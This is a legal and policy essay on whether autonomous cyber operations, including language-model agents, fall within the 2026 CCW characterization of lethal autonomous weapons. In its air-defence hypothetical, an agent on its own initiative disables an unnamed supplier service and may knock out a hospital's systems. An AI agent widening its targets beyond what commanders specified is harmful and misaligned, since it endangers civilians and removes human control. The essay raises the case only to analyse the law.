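# Autonomous cyber capabilities and the debate on lethal autonomous weapons

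## Two debates about machines that act without a human

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Once a person switches the system on, it attacks based on sensor readings and stored target characteristics, so the person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The nearest equivalent in software is an autonomous cyber capability, a program that, once started, chooses its own steps or targets in a cyber operation without a human approving each one. A cyber operation uses software and networks to enter, observe, disrupt or damage another party's computers or what they control.

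Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but they have discussed state activity on networks mainly in groups set up by the UN General Assembly's First Committee. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, found virtually no overlap between participants in the two debates. The Geneva debate has mostly focused on hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, describes a system with sensors and an "onboard weapon", and UNIDIR's *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026) sorts its scenarios into air, land and naval.

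In September 2026, the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus a report that includes a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the group two years to develop an instrument. Anews reported that they left open whether it will be legally binding.

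### Three questions that people run together

One way to ask whether cyber belongs in the autonomous weapons debate is to ask whether software that carries out attacks can itself be an autonomous weapon. The answer depends on the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and Vignard pointed out that this wording does not exclude software. By contrast, the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons explicitly exempts cyberspace systems. According to people familiar with the drafting, the department exempted them for practical reasons, because cyber raised special problems that would have delayed a policy it needed urgently. The exemption is therefore weak evidence that the drafters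 thought software was a different kind of thing.

A separate question is whether rules on human control should cover autonomous cyber operations. "Meaningful human control" is the idea that people must keep enough knowledge, judgement and power to intervene when force is used, though states disagree on exactly what it requires. A government could deny that software is a weapon in the CCW's sense and still insist that a commander understand and approve what an intrusion program will do. Vignard warned the CCW's parties that their discussions of human control could have normative or even legal consequences for cyber operations.

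The question may also be whether an enemy can hack an autonomous drone, gun or missile, in which case the cyber operation is a threat to the weapon. The CCW's parties noted in 2016 that the "risks posed by cyber operations in relation to LAWS" deserved further consideration. A diplomat who worries about hijacked drones may still want no rule on offensive software. Vignard saw many links between the two subjects but opposed merging the talks, partly because cyber operations complicate UN Charter concepts such as "territory" and "armed attack" in a way that physical weapons do not.

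### The convention and its consensus rule

The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW) dates from October 1980 and entered into force in December 1983. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists 128 parties. Its main text is a framework of general provisions, and five separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Under Article 4, a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may take up the others later or never. Participation therefore varies by protocol. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 119 parties to the protocol on fragments in July 2023 and 97 to the one on explosive remnants.

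Any party to the convention may propose a protocol on a further category of conventional weapons. States can act early, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. But the convention applies only in armed conflict, which since a 2001 amendment has included civil wars but not riots or isolated acts of violence. Newer protocols may adjust their own scope to some extent, but one with the usual scope would not cover hacking between states at peace.

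The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a few objectors can block what most want. At the review conference of December 2021, a majority favoured opening negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but the conference agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022. Human Rights Watch, an interested party because it campaigns for a treaty, held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible in *Killer Robots* (2021). The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), which has done the detailed work since 2017, also decides by consensus. Its mandate, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is to formulate the elements of an instrument "by consensus". A state that wanted software included in the text or excluded from it would therefore succeed only if no other party objected.

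### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to every weapon, whether or not a special protocol covers it. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) sets out the three principles that matter most when one side strikes the other.

Distinction requires the parties to direct operations only against military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. To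 put these two rules into practice, the duty to take precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that avoid or minimise civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances allow, and cancel or postpone the attack if the expected harm turns out to be excessive.

All of this assumes a person who can form an expectation and revise it. A summary from the GGE's 2020 round listed, as a possible basis for agreement, that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A person is still responsible for the result even if a program does the verifying and weighing.

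### Why "attack" is a disputed word

Proportionality and most of the precautions apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. A bombing clearly meets this definition, but it is less clear whether a cyber operation does when it stops a radar, a bank or a water plant from working without damaging any component.

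Some governments take the restrictive view that an operation is an attack only if the attacker can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or physically damage objects. Others, along with the ICRC, take the expansive view that the loss of a system's function is enough. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned "attack" in their published positions. Six leaned toward the restrictive view, twelve leaned toward the expansive one, and six had not committed to either. Most governments have stated no position.

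Governments differ widely on what counts as an attack, as the statements collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* show. Israel requires physical damage, and gives as an example of an attack a power cut at a military airfield that is expected to make an aircraft crash. Costa Rica counts any disabling of a computer, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not". France takes a middle position on temporary outages, which it counts as attacks if the adversary has to act to restore the system. New Zealand's position is harder to classify. It refers to physical damage, "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". The Cyber Law Toolkit places New Zealand among the states for which disabling a system can suffice, but Biggio and Kastelic read the same sentence as covering only permanent and irreversible loss.

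States also disagree about whether data is an "object" that IHL can protect. Of the eleven that have addressed the question, seven say yes, two say no and two want more study. Biggio and Kastelic work through an example in which an armed force sends data-destroying malware against the control system of a power grid. The grid feeds two data centres, one military and the other holding civilian social security records. If the planners expect fires, everyone agrees that this is an attack. If they expect only data loss, a government with restrictive views on both questions sees no attack and has no proportionality assessment to make, while one with expansive views must weigh the lost civilian records against the military gain.

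The law still requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians in operations below the threshold. Biggio and Kastelic also state that such operations may be directed only against military objectives, although in their worked example they mention only constant care and "other special protections." This leaves many of these operations lightly regulated.

### The stages of a cyber operation

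A missile strike has one moment that obviously calls for a decision, while a cyber operation has many, spread over weeks or months.

| Stage | What happens | What a person normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns what systems the other side runs and what they connect to | Which network to study, and when the picture is good enough to go on |
| Access | The attacker gains a first entry | Whether to enter at all, and through whose systems |
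| Movement inside the network | The attacker widens that access until it includes the system that matters | Where to go next, what to leave alone, whether to stop |
| Effect | Disruption, damage or loss follows | Whether to proceed, when, against which systems and for how long |

Access and movement make up the intrusion. A careful government requires its most formal approval at the last stage. France, for instance, states that its cyber means go through the targeting procedures its armed forces already use for other weapons. The law on attacks also begins to apply late. Germany and Costa Rica both hold that merely intruding into a network and copying data is not an attack, and France reports that most of its wartime cyber operations stay below the threshold of an attack.

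Most of the choices therefore come before the rules on attacks apply, and they shape the later ones. A missile's flight path makes little difference to what it destroys, but an operator who gains control of a server shared by many customers changes which machines are at risk. If software carries out the intrusion and a human approves only the final effect, the human may control less than it seems.

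### Automated and autonomous

An automated program carries out a response its designers fixed in advance, such as blocking a connection when a certain pattern of traffic appears. An autonomous program receives an objective and works out the steps itself. The line between them is not sharp. Vignard observed that automated network defences already act too fast for people to watch in real time, and asked at what point such a response becomes autonomous. She cited Edward Snowden's allegation that a US National Security Agency programme, MonsterMind, might strike back automatically at the source of an attack. Either a fixed rule or a system that reasons about who the attacker is could do that, and either could hit the wrong party.

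The Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service in 1980, counts against Vignard's expectation that machine learning would mark the difference. It searches, tracks, fires and assesses the kill without operator input during the engagement, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It does not need to be sophisticated to meet a definition based on selecting and engaging targets. By that standard, malware that disables every machine matching a stored description also selects its targets, however simple its rules. A language-model agent (a general-purpose language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps) can choose the steps as well. Rules on human control depend mainly on which decisions a person has handed over, which is a separate question from how sophisticated the program is.

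### An air-defence network and a hospital

Suppose two states are at war. One side's commander instructs a language-model agent to disable the enemy's air-defence command network for six hours. The commander approves the objective and the start time, and the agent handles the rest. The command network and a civilian hospital run software from the same commercial supplier.

The network is an easy case for distinction. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars among objects that are military objectives by their nature, and an air-defence command network plausibly belongs with them. The supplier's computers are not military objectives by nature and could at most become so through use. The ICRC considers objects in this second category riskier targets for autonomous weapons because they can revert to purely civilian use before the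 strike.

Governments disagree on whether the six-hour outage is an attack. It is one under Costa Rica's position. Under Israel's, it is one only if the planners expect physical harm to follow, such as a crash. Under France's, much depends on whether the defenders must repair the network or service returns by itself. Denmark requires injury, death or physical damage, but it counts substantial destruction that follows as a foreseeable secondary effect, and several other states also include indirect harm. The Cyber Law Toolkit gives the example of intensive-care patients who die after a cyber operation on a power network cuts off their hospital. If the planners could reasonably foresee deaths at the hospital, the operation would be an attack even under the positions of many governments that would not consider the outage alone to be one.

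Whether the agent chooses a target depends on how precisely humans have specified it. If military staff have identified the particular machines to disable and the agent only finds a way to them, the agent has chosen the route but not the target. A US Senate bill in the GovInfo collection would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous, because it engages only targets "previously selected by a human operator". If the staff describe the network only by its function and the agent works out which machines belong to it, the agent is selecting the targets. The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) supports that reading, because a system does not fall outside the characterization just because a human sets the parameters of the target. How precise a description must be before the human has done the selecting is a matter of degree and will be disputed.

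The clearest case of an agent choosing a target is when it finds the command network hard to reach and instead disables a supplier's service that the network depends on. Nobody named that service, so the agent decided which system would be affected, and that is the most useful test of whether it chose the target. The agent may have achieved the commander's aim exactly and also taken down the hospital's system.

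Damage could also spread to the hospital even if the agent chose no target there. IHL addresses that failure to limit effects through its ban on indiscriminate attacks, and a bad human plan could produce the same result. The case is more awkward if the agent passes through the hospital's computers on its way to the command network and harms nothing. Under the German and Costa Rican positions, it has attacked no one, and it has hardly "engaged" the hospital as a weapon engages a target. But it has taken a military operation into the hospital's systems without anyone deciding that it should.

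## Whether the definition of an autonomous weapon covers software

A rule on autonomous weapons would apply to the agent in the air-defence example only if the agent, or something it forms part of, counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition with the widest support is in paragraph 25 of CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the report that the Geneva expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. As EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

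Those words neither mention software nor exclude it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, France and Sweden praised the draft as neutral about technology, and Chile stressed that it covers more than systems with artificial intelligence. But the delegates gave examples of drones, mines, missiles and ships' guns. The neutral wording could cover malware, but it isn't evidence that anyone meant to include it.

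### How the wording changed

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* lists the main disputes over the characterization as existing defensive systems, the role of a human operator, and the distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that the group was still debating a revised version in September 2025. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 differs from the adopted sentence in ways that matter for software.

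| | 18 December 2025 | Chair's proposal, 31 August 2026 | Adopted 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts relate | "functionally integrated combination" | parts that "operate together" | parts "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | operates "to identify, select and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
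| Lethality | Not in the main sentence | "with lethal force" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | No intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" | The same as on 31 August |

The wording on lethality came very late. A United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September the chair asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone because it might still change. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria complained the following week about changes to the report as a whole that "a few delegations" had brought "at last minute".

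The December draft also opened with a limit, "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark unsettled wording. South Africa read out the same opening on 31 August, and the chair later told the preparatory meeting that the characterization sits within the framework of the convention. The limit changes little for missiles but matters a great deal for software, because states mostly hack each other in peacetime, when the convention does not apply. The limit also gives governments that want to exclude software a second argument, since the convention deals with "conventional weapons" and does not define them.

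Three sub-paragraphs qualify the main sentence. In the drafts that delegations debated on 31 August, sub-paragraph (a) keeps a system within the characterization even if a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but excludes it if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Sub-paragraph (b) includes lethal systems even when they are used only to injure people or damage objects. Sub-paragraph (c) leaves the characterization open to later change. In December it mentioned only the possible exclusion of certain types of system, but by August, according to Pakistan, it also mentioned inclusion. States could therefore use (c) to add software expressly or to rule it out.

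### Whether malware is a weapon

A drone armed with a missile plainly contains a weapon, and its cameras, processors and radio links are technological components. On 31 August delegations hardly argued about the word "weapons" in paragraph 25, though they disputed nearly every other part of it.

Lawyers disagree about whether malware can be a weapon. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how existing international law applies to cyber operations, classes software as a cyber weapon if it is used, designed or intended to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the manual's experts counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical components. The manual's wider term, "means of cyber warfare", covers cyber weapons and their associated systems. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, had taken a similar view in *Methods and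 Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013), where a computer or program becomes a weapon if it is used, designed or intended to have violent consequences.

Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argued in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods of Warfare* (2019) that cyber capabilities are neither weapons nor means of warfare, although an operation that uses them can be a method of warfare. They reasoned that a weapon harms its target directly, as a bomb does by blast, whereas code only gives a machine instructions and any harm comes from what the machine then does. Schmitt had changed his position, having earlier directed the Tallinn project, which took the opposite view.

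Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, altered the speed of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran until many of them failed. It was a weapon under the Tallinn approach, because its makers designed it to destroy equipment. Under Biller and Schmitt's approach it was not, because the centrifuges' own motion caused the damage. That position is consistent, but it makes the label depend on whether the attacker's or the target's machine supplies the energy. This seems a poor basis for deciding which systems need human control, since the equipment is destroyed in both cases.

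Governments can often avoid deciding whether software is a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a ministry can review malware without deciding which of the three it is. Governments applying paragraph 25 do have to decide, because it requires at least one weapon. A government that accepts Biller and Schmitt's argument can exclude every purely digital operation from the characterization simply because no weapon is involved, whatever the software can do.

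### Components that operate together

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! illustrates this requirement with a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station contributes to the weapon but is not part of it.

Delegations disagreed about what should count as part of the system. Russia wanted the definition to cover attack elements and command elements housed in separate units. Israel feared that "functionally integrated" would cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely relies on, and proposed "their integral technological components". The chair chose "operate together" as simpler language with the same meaning, according to the United Nations transcript from that afternoon. Pakistan accepted it on the understanding that it covers parts spread across separate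 units. Australia said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that only provide information to a weapon.

EJIL: Talk! doubts that the meaning is unchanged. Engineers integrate a launcher with a missile deliberately, but parts can operate together much more loosely. In a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so it is not always possible to tell in advance which combination makes up the weapon system.

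This looser wording suits software well. A language-model agent may run on a company's servers, send commands through a second set of machines and leave small programs on a third. None of these has to be a weapon to count as a component. If the agent picks targets for a missile battery and the battery fires without further human choice, the combination fits paragraph 25 whether or not the code itself is a weapon. That question still matters for an agent that works alone against a computer network, because the system then includes no missile battery.

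### Capability instead of purpose

Israel and India asked for a definition based on what a system is "designed to" do. China proposed a narrower one that would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate worried that a broad definition could accidentally include equipment for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, because such equipment could kill someone in extreme circumstances.

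The chair refused, replying that armies have often used weapons for something other than their original purpose. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove. According to a further United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the report's adoption that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function decides whether it falls within the characterization. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them.

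A general-purpose agent that writes code, books travel and tests networks for weaknesses may also be capable of shutting down a hospital's ventilators. If capability is all that matters, the agent could meet most of paragraph 25 on the day its developer releases it, even if nobody ever uses it to attack a hospital. This problem does not arise with missiles, which have few peaceful uses. Nobody appears to have discussed the problem for software that week.

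The word "weapons" prevents this result. The anti-aircraft gun was already a weapon before anyone aimed it at a tank, so the chair's example shows only that a weapon remains one when its use changes, not that a capable tool is a weapon. The usual tests for a cyber weapon, those of the Tallinn experts and Boothby, depend on design, intention or use. Purpose therefore still helps determine what counts as a "weapon", even though the chair ruled it out as a test for the system as a whole.

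The most workable reading treats a destructive program as the weapon and the agent as a component, like a warhead and its guidance system. An agent would then count as an autonomous weapon only if it carried destructive code, such as a program written to wreck generators. But an intruder with an administrator's password can often shut a system down with the owner's ordinary commands, without any destructive program. Under the Tallinn experts' test, those commands could become a weapon through use. In that case, a government that inspected an agent during development could not tell whether it was an autonomous weapon.

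### Identifying, selecting and engaging a target

A system must perform all three functions to meet the definition. Norway had preferred a version in which identification was an alternative, and called requiring all three a big concession. South Africa asked for the wording "positively identify". Norway objected that this would exclude systems that identify targets badly, which it considered the most worrying.

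Software can identify and select targets by examining a network, recognising the machines that match a description and choosing among them. "Engage" is harder to apply to software. A gun engages a target by firing, but an intruder may spend weeks inside a system before doing anything to it. The most natural equivalent is the moment when the software begins to cause its effect. Entry alone would then not be engagement, which is consistent with the view of Germany and Costa Rica that intrusion by itself is not an attack. However, Ireland mentioned "non-kinetic targeting" without force, such as the use of surveillance assets, so not every delegate tied targeting to a strike.

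Most of the argument over sub-paragraph (a) concerned how specific a human's instructions must be for the human, rather than the machine, to have selected the target. The ICRC warned that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general, and that a weapon that searches for any tank would then fall outside the characterization. Pakistan objected that personnel usually define groups by characteristics, so the exclusion might leave little for the rule to cover. In his statement before adoption, the chair addressed the concern by explaining that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to strike, the system stays within the characterization.

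This gives a firmer test for the air-defence example than the December draft did. Staff who list the servers at a known command post have determined a specific group, while staff who describe the machines only by function have named a category. Stuxnet is harder to classify because it spread to many computers but released its damaging code only where it found a particular configuration of industrial controllers. A configuration is a characteristic, which suggests that the definition covers Stuxnet. But the description was so narrow that it seems to have been a way of recognising one plant its makers had already chosen, so on balance Stuxnet appears to have had a specific target.

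Brazil and Pakistan wanted a further condition, that a human also determine when or in what circumstances the weapon engages. They argued that a munition able to loiter for days may strike its designated target in circumstances the operator never foresaw. Türkiye and Singapore objected that the definition would then cover existing missiles and loitering munitions. Brazil and Pakistan's concern applies at least as strongly to malware that lies dormant for months while the owner of the infected machine adds new services to it. The understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September depends only on who determined the target.

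### The dispute over "lethal"

The group's mandate uses the word "lethal", but international humanitarian law has no such category. The December draft included the word in the name of the systems it described, but its main sentence set no test for lethality. Clause B added that a lethal system is not excluded from the characterization just because someone can use it only to damage objects. Opponents of including software could cite the name, while supporters could cite clause B.

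Russia wanted the definition's main sentence to require "causing death to a person", because otherwise the definition would cover damage to infrastructure alone and exceed the mandate. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea asked for "with lethal force". Switzerland, Austria, Panama, Ireland and others resisted. Panama asked what would follow if a civilian lost a limb and survived. Norway pointed out that if the test were an actual death, nobody could classify a weapon until after it had fired.

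On the afternoon of 31 August the chair inserted "with lethal force" and told Panama that he needed the words for consensus. Brazil then suggested replacing "lethal" with "physical". Its delegate explained that many delegations wanted to leave out systems that armed forces use in war but that do not always produce "kinetic or physical effects", and that "physical" would exclude them. He did not use the word "cyber", but his proposal bore on it more directly than anything else in that day's debate. Bangladesh could accept Brazil's change.

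The adopted text contains neither "lethal force" nor "physical force". Tests based on the two terms give the same result for many weapons, but they can give opposite results for software. An agent that can do nothing worse than destroy unattended pumps in a remote pipeline might well satisfy a test of physical effects, but it fails a test of loss of life. An agent that can erase a hospital's drug records may use no physical force on anyone, yet patients could die as a result.

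The scope of sub-paragraph (b) depends on how one reads it with the main sentence. Australia held that a system must be capable of lethal force, and that (b) keeps such a system in the characterization even when someone uses it non-lethally. France believed the characterization would still include systems designed to damage objects. When Senegal asked whether systems without lethal force would be excluded, the chair answered that (b) kept them in. His later statement for the record fits Australia's reading better, because it makes capability govern the manner of engagement too. A program that cannot kill anyone is therefore probably outside the September 2026 characterization, even if it can do enormous damage.

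The adopted sentence does not specify how directly a weapon must cause death, and a program that can cut power can, in some places, kill. If indirect deaths count, the lethality test excludes only narrow tools, and few powerful hacking tools are that narrow. Excluding ordinary software then depends almost entirely on the word "weapons". If only direct deaths count, most cyber operations fail the test, and governments that want to exclude them do not need to argue about what counts as a weapon.

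International humanitarian law would still apply to a wartime operation that fell outside paragraph 25, as France pointed out on 31 August and the chair agreed. The operation would be exempt only from the extra measures written for autonomous weapons.

### No intervention by a human operator

For a physical weapon, this phrase refers to the period after activation. A crew that switches on a ship's gun and lets it fire at incoming missiles does not intervene in each engagement. The December draft made this explicit with the words "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identification, selection and engagement. The adopted sentence omits those words, although sub-paragraph (a) still makes clear that earlier programming by a human does not exclude a system from the definition.

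Software meets this condition more easily than any of the others. An agent that receives an objective and works alone until it finishes operates without human intervention. If an officer approves each command, there is human intervention, at least formally. A check by a second program does not count, however capable the program is, because the text requires a human being. The result would be the same under the Pentagon's rules, which, Sari notes, define an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The definition does not settle whether an officer who approves hundreds of commands without understanding them has really intervened, which is a question about the quality of control.

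### The Red Cross and Pentagon definitions

The ICRC's current definition covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It does not require lethality, so a system that only destroys objects qualifies. For software, the difficulty is deciding what counts as "force". Wrecking a turbine through its controller seems to count as force and copying a file does not, but a temporary outage is less clear. The ICRC already accepts that loss of function can make an operation an attack, which suggests a fairly broad reading of "force", though an attack and an application of force may not be the same.

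In August 2026 the ICRC called the characterization then in the draft report "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. That draft had no lethality test in its main sentence. The wording of 4 September adds one, which narrows the characterization in the way that most affects software, so the ICRC's endorsement does not necessarily apply to it.

Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon system counts as autonomous if an operator only has to activate it and it can then select and engage targets by itself. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the 2012 exemption for cyber systems, which now refers to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Sari's 2026 paper still cites the January 2023 version. The reported hurry to finish the policy explains the original exemption better than the decision to keep it eleven years later, so by 2023 the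 department had probably come to prefer handling cyber elsewhere. The exemption is also mild evidence that the definition is wide enough to cover software, since otherwise there would have been little need for it.

### Four cases

The table below assumes that there is an armed conflict and that destructive software can be a weapon, as the Tallinn experts hold. On Biller and Schmitt's view, only the drone would still count as a weapon. In the air-defence case, staff have described the network only by its function. In the drone case, the agent breaks into an armed drone and then chooses what to fire at. If a human took over the controls and chose the targets instead, the drone would only have a different operator.

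The drone fits the September 2026 wording best of the four, because it is undisputedly a weapon and can kill. It also shows why the change to "operating together" could matter. Under the December wording, a lawyer could argue that the agent and the drone were never "functionally integrated", because nobody built them as one system. But they do operate together once the agent has control of the drone.

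| Case | December 2025 draft | September 2026 characterization | ICRC definition | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Probably covered. It recognised its target by set characteristics and damaged objects. | Probably not. Its makers seem to have chosen the specific plant, and its capacity to kill is uncertain. | Probably covered, if recognising a pre-selected plant counts as selecting a target. | Exempt as a cyber capability. |
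| Agent sent to disable an air-defence network | Covered if causing an outage counts as engaging a target. | Covered only if the agent is also capable of causing deaths. The link to the hospital makes that arguable. | Depends on whether a six-hour outage is "force". | Exempt. |
| Agent that only deletes data | Doubtful. It depends on whether erasing data damages an object. | Not covered, unless losing the data could kill someone and indirect deaths count. | Doubtful. Deletion would have to count as "force". | Exempt. |
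| Agent that takes over an armed drone and selects its targets | The armed drone fits. Whether the agent is "functionally integrated" with it is open to argument. | Covered. | Covered. | The intrusion is exempt. The armed drone that then selects targets fits the definition. |

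## How cyber fell between two UN processes

The Geneva definition does not mention software, and governments there have seldom discussed whether it should. When they first took up autonomous weapons in 2014, other diplomats had been dealing with cyber operations at the UN for sixteen years.

### Separate beginnings

Russia sponsored the first resolution on "information security" in the General Assembly's First Committee in 1998. Vignard describes five small groups of governmental experts that then studied the subject, up to 2017. The first met in 2004 and 2005 and could not agree on a report. The next three agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. They confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and recommended voluntary norms of state behaviour. The fifth group ended in June 2017 without agreement.

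The UN first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights issue. In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". He worried about governments using drones to kill members of armed groups, and about what would happen if such machines chose their own targets. Governments in Geneva considered this a matter of arms control and the law of war, so they moved it to the CCW the following year. The weapons debate therefore started from armed drones, while the cyber debate had started from the security of information networks, and a diplomat could follow one for years without needing to know about the other.

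The CCW's parties held a week of informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016. The mandate for the 2016 meeting, which UNODA reproduces, covered emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired that meeting, recommended a formal group. He listed cyber operations among the topics it would need to consider, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The Fifth Review Conference created the group on 16 December 2016 and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. The decision, as published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), again tied the work to the convention's objectives and purposes.

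Before the group's 2017 session, its chair circulated a "food-for-thought" paper. Vignard noted that one of its questions was whether autonomous systems are best pictured as physical robots or as virtual machines. This gave any government that wanted software included in the talks a very good opportunity to raise it.

By the following spring the discussion was about hardware. GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) describes two examples that delegations examined in April. One was an existing defence against rockets, artillery and mortars. The other was a torpedo-carrying underwater vessel, still in development, that would use sonar and a ship registry to tell military vessels from civilian ones. The summary also sets out four ways of characterizing autonomous weapons. In one of them, the "separative approach", delegations would set aside any characteristic not relevant to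 the convention's objectives and purposes. That would have let them drop software without arguing about it, although the summary does not record anyone using the approach that way.

### Different officials and different rules of entry

Vignard blamed the lack of contact between the two debates mostly on how governments had organised them. Both used bodies called Groups of Governmental Experts, but these differed greatly in who could take part. Any party to the CCW could attend the weapons group, and outside experts and campaigners took part. The cyber groups had between 15 and 25 member states and met in private, and other governments, regional organisations, companies and campaigners could not even observe. The officials who followed the two subjects also usually came from different sections of their foreign ministries.

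The two sets of officials also discussed different subjects. In Geneva, delegates argued about meaningful human control and the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons. Vignard found that the cyber groups discussed neither. Campaigners had helped push autonomous weapons up the international agenda but had done nothing comparable on the security side of cyber operations. Each set of officials tended to discuss its technology as if it were developing in isolation.

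Vignard observed the lack of overlap but did not publish a count of delegates, so it is hard to say how complete the separation was. Her paper also shows that some governments knew the subjects were connected. UNIDIR had convened a meeting on cyber, artificial intelligence and autonomy in November 2015, and Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland helped fund the activities that led to the paper. Germany chaired the informal weapons meetings in spring 2016, and the Netherlands chaired the formal group from 2024 to 2026. Ignorance of the connection therefore does not fully explain why cyber fell between the two processes, at least for Germany and the Netherlands.

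A few people outside government followed both subjects. Allison Pytlak of Reaching Critical Will spoke at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held alongside the April 2018 session. She said that "cyber-attack" had more than 15 working definitions across ten countries, NATO and a think tank, and that people in the field were talking past one another. Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018) reports that she called for common terms across disciplines, but not that she asked the CCW to cover cyber operations.

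### The cyber talks open up

The cyber group broke down in June 2017, mainly over how international law applies to cyber conflict. In December 2018 the General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. One championed by the United States created a sixth closed expert group, while a Russian one created an open-ended working group that every UN member could join. That working group began in 2019, and a second one continued until July 2025.

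Any government with a delegate at the weapons talks in Geneva could now also take part in the cyber talks in New York, so closed membership, one of Vignard's explanations, no longer applied. If it had been the main obstacle, one might expect delegates to have raised human control in New York after 2019.

Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that states discussed AI at the working group's last session. Indonesia, Singapore, Colombia, the African Group and others wanted attention to the security risks of new technologies, including AI-generated malware. The United States and Israel warned that dwelling on risks could overshadow the opportunities. The European Union urged delegates to avoid duplicating work done in other forums, particularly on AI.

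The final report covers the subject only briefly. Paragraph 20 covers risks from emerging technologies. Delegates shortened paragraph 26, on AI and quantum computing, though it still refers to large language models. The report contains no concrete measures on either technology. Digital Watch's account of the debate on threats mentions no proposal on how much a program may decide for itself or whether a person must approve its actions. In that account, delegates mostly described risks from what people could make with AI, such as malware and deepfakes. An AI system that conducts an intrusion on its own raises a different problem, because the people responsible may not know which networks it has entered.

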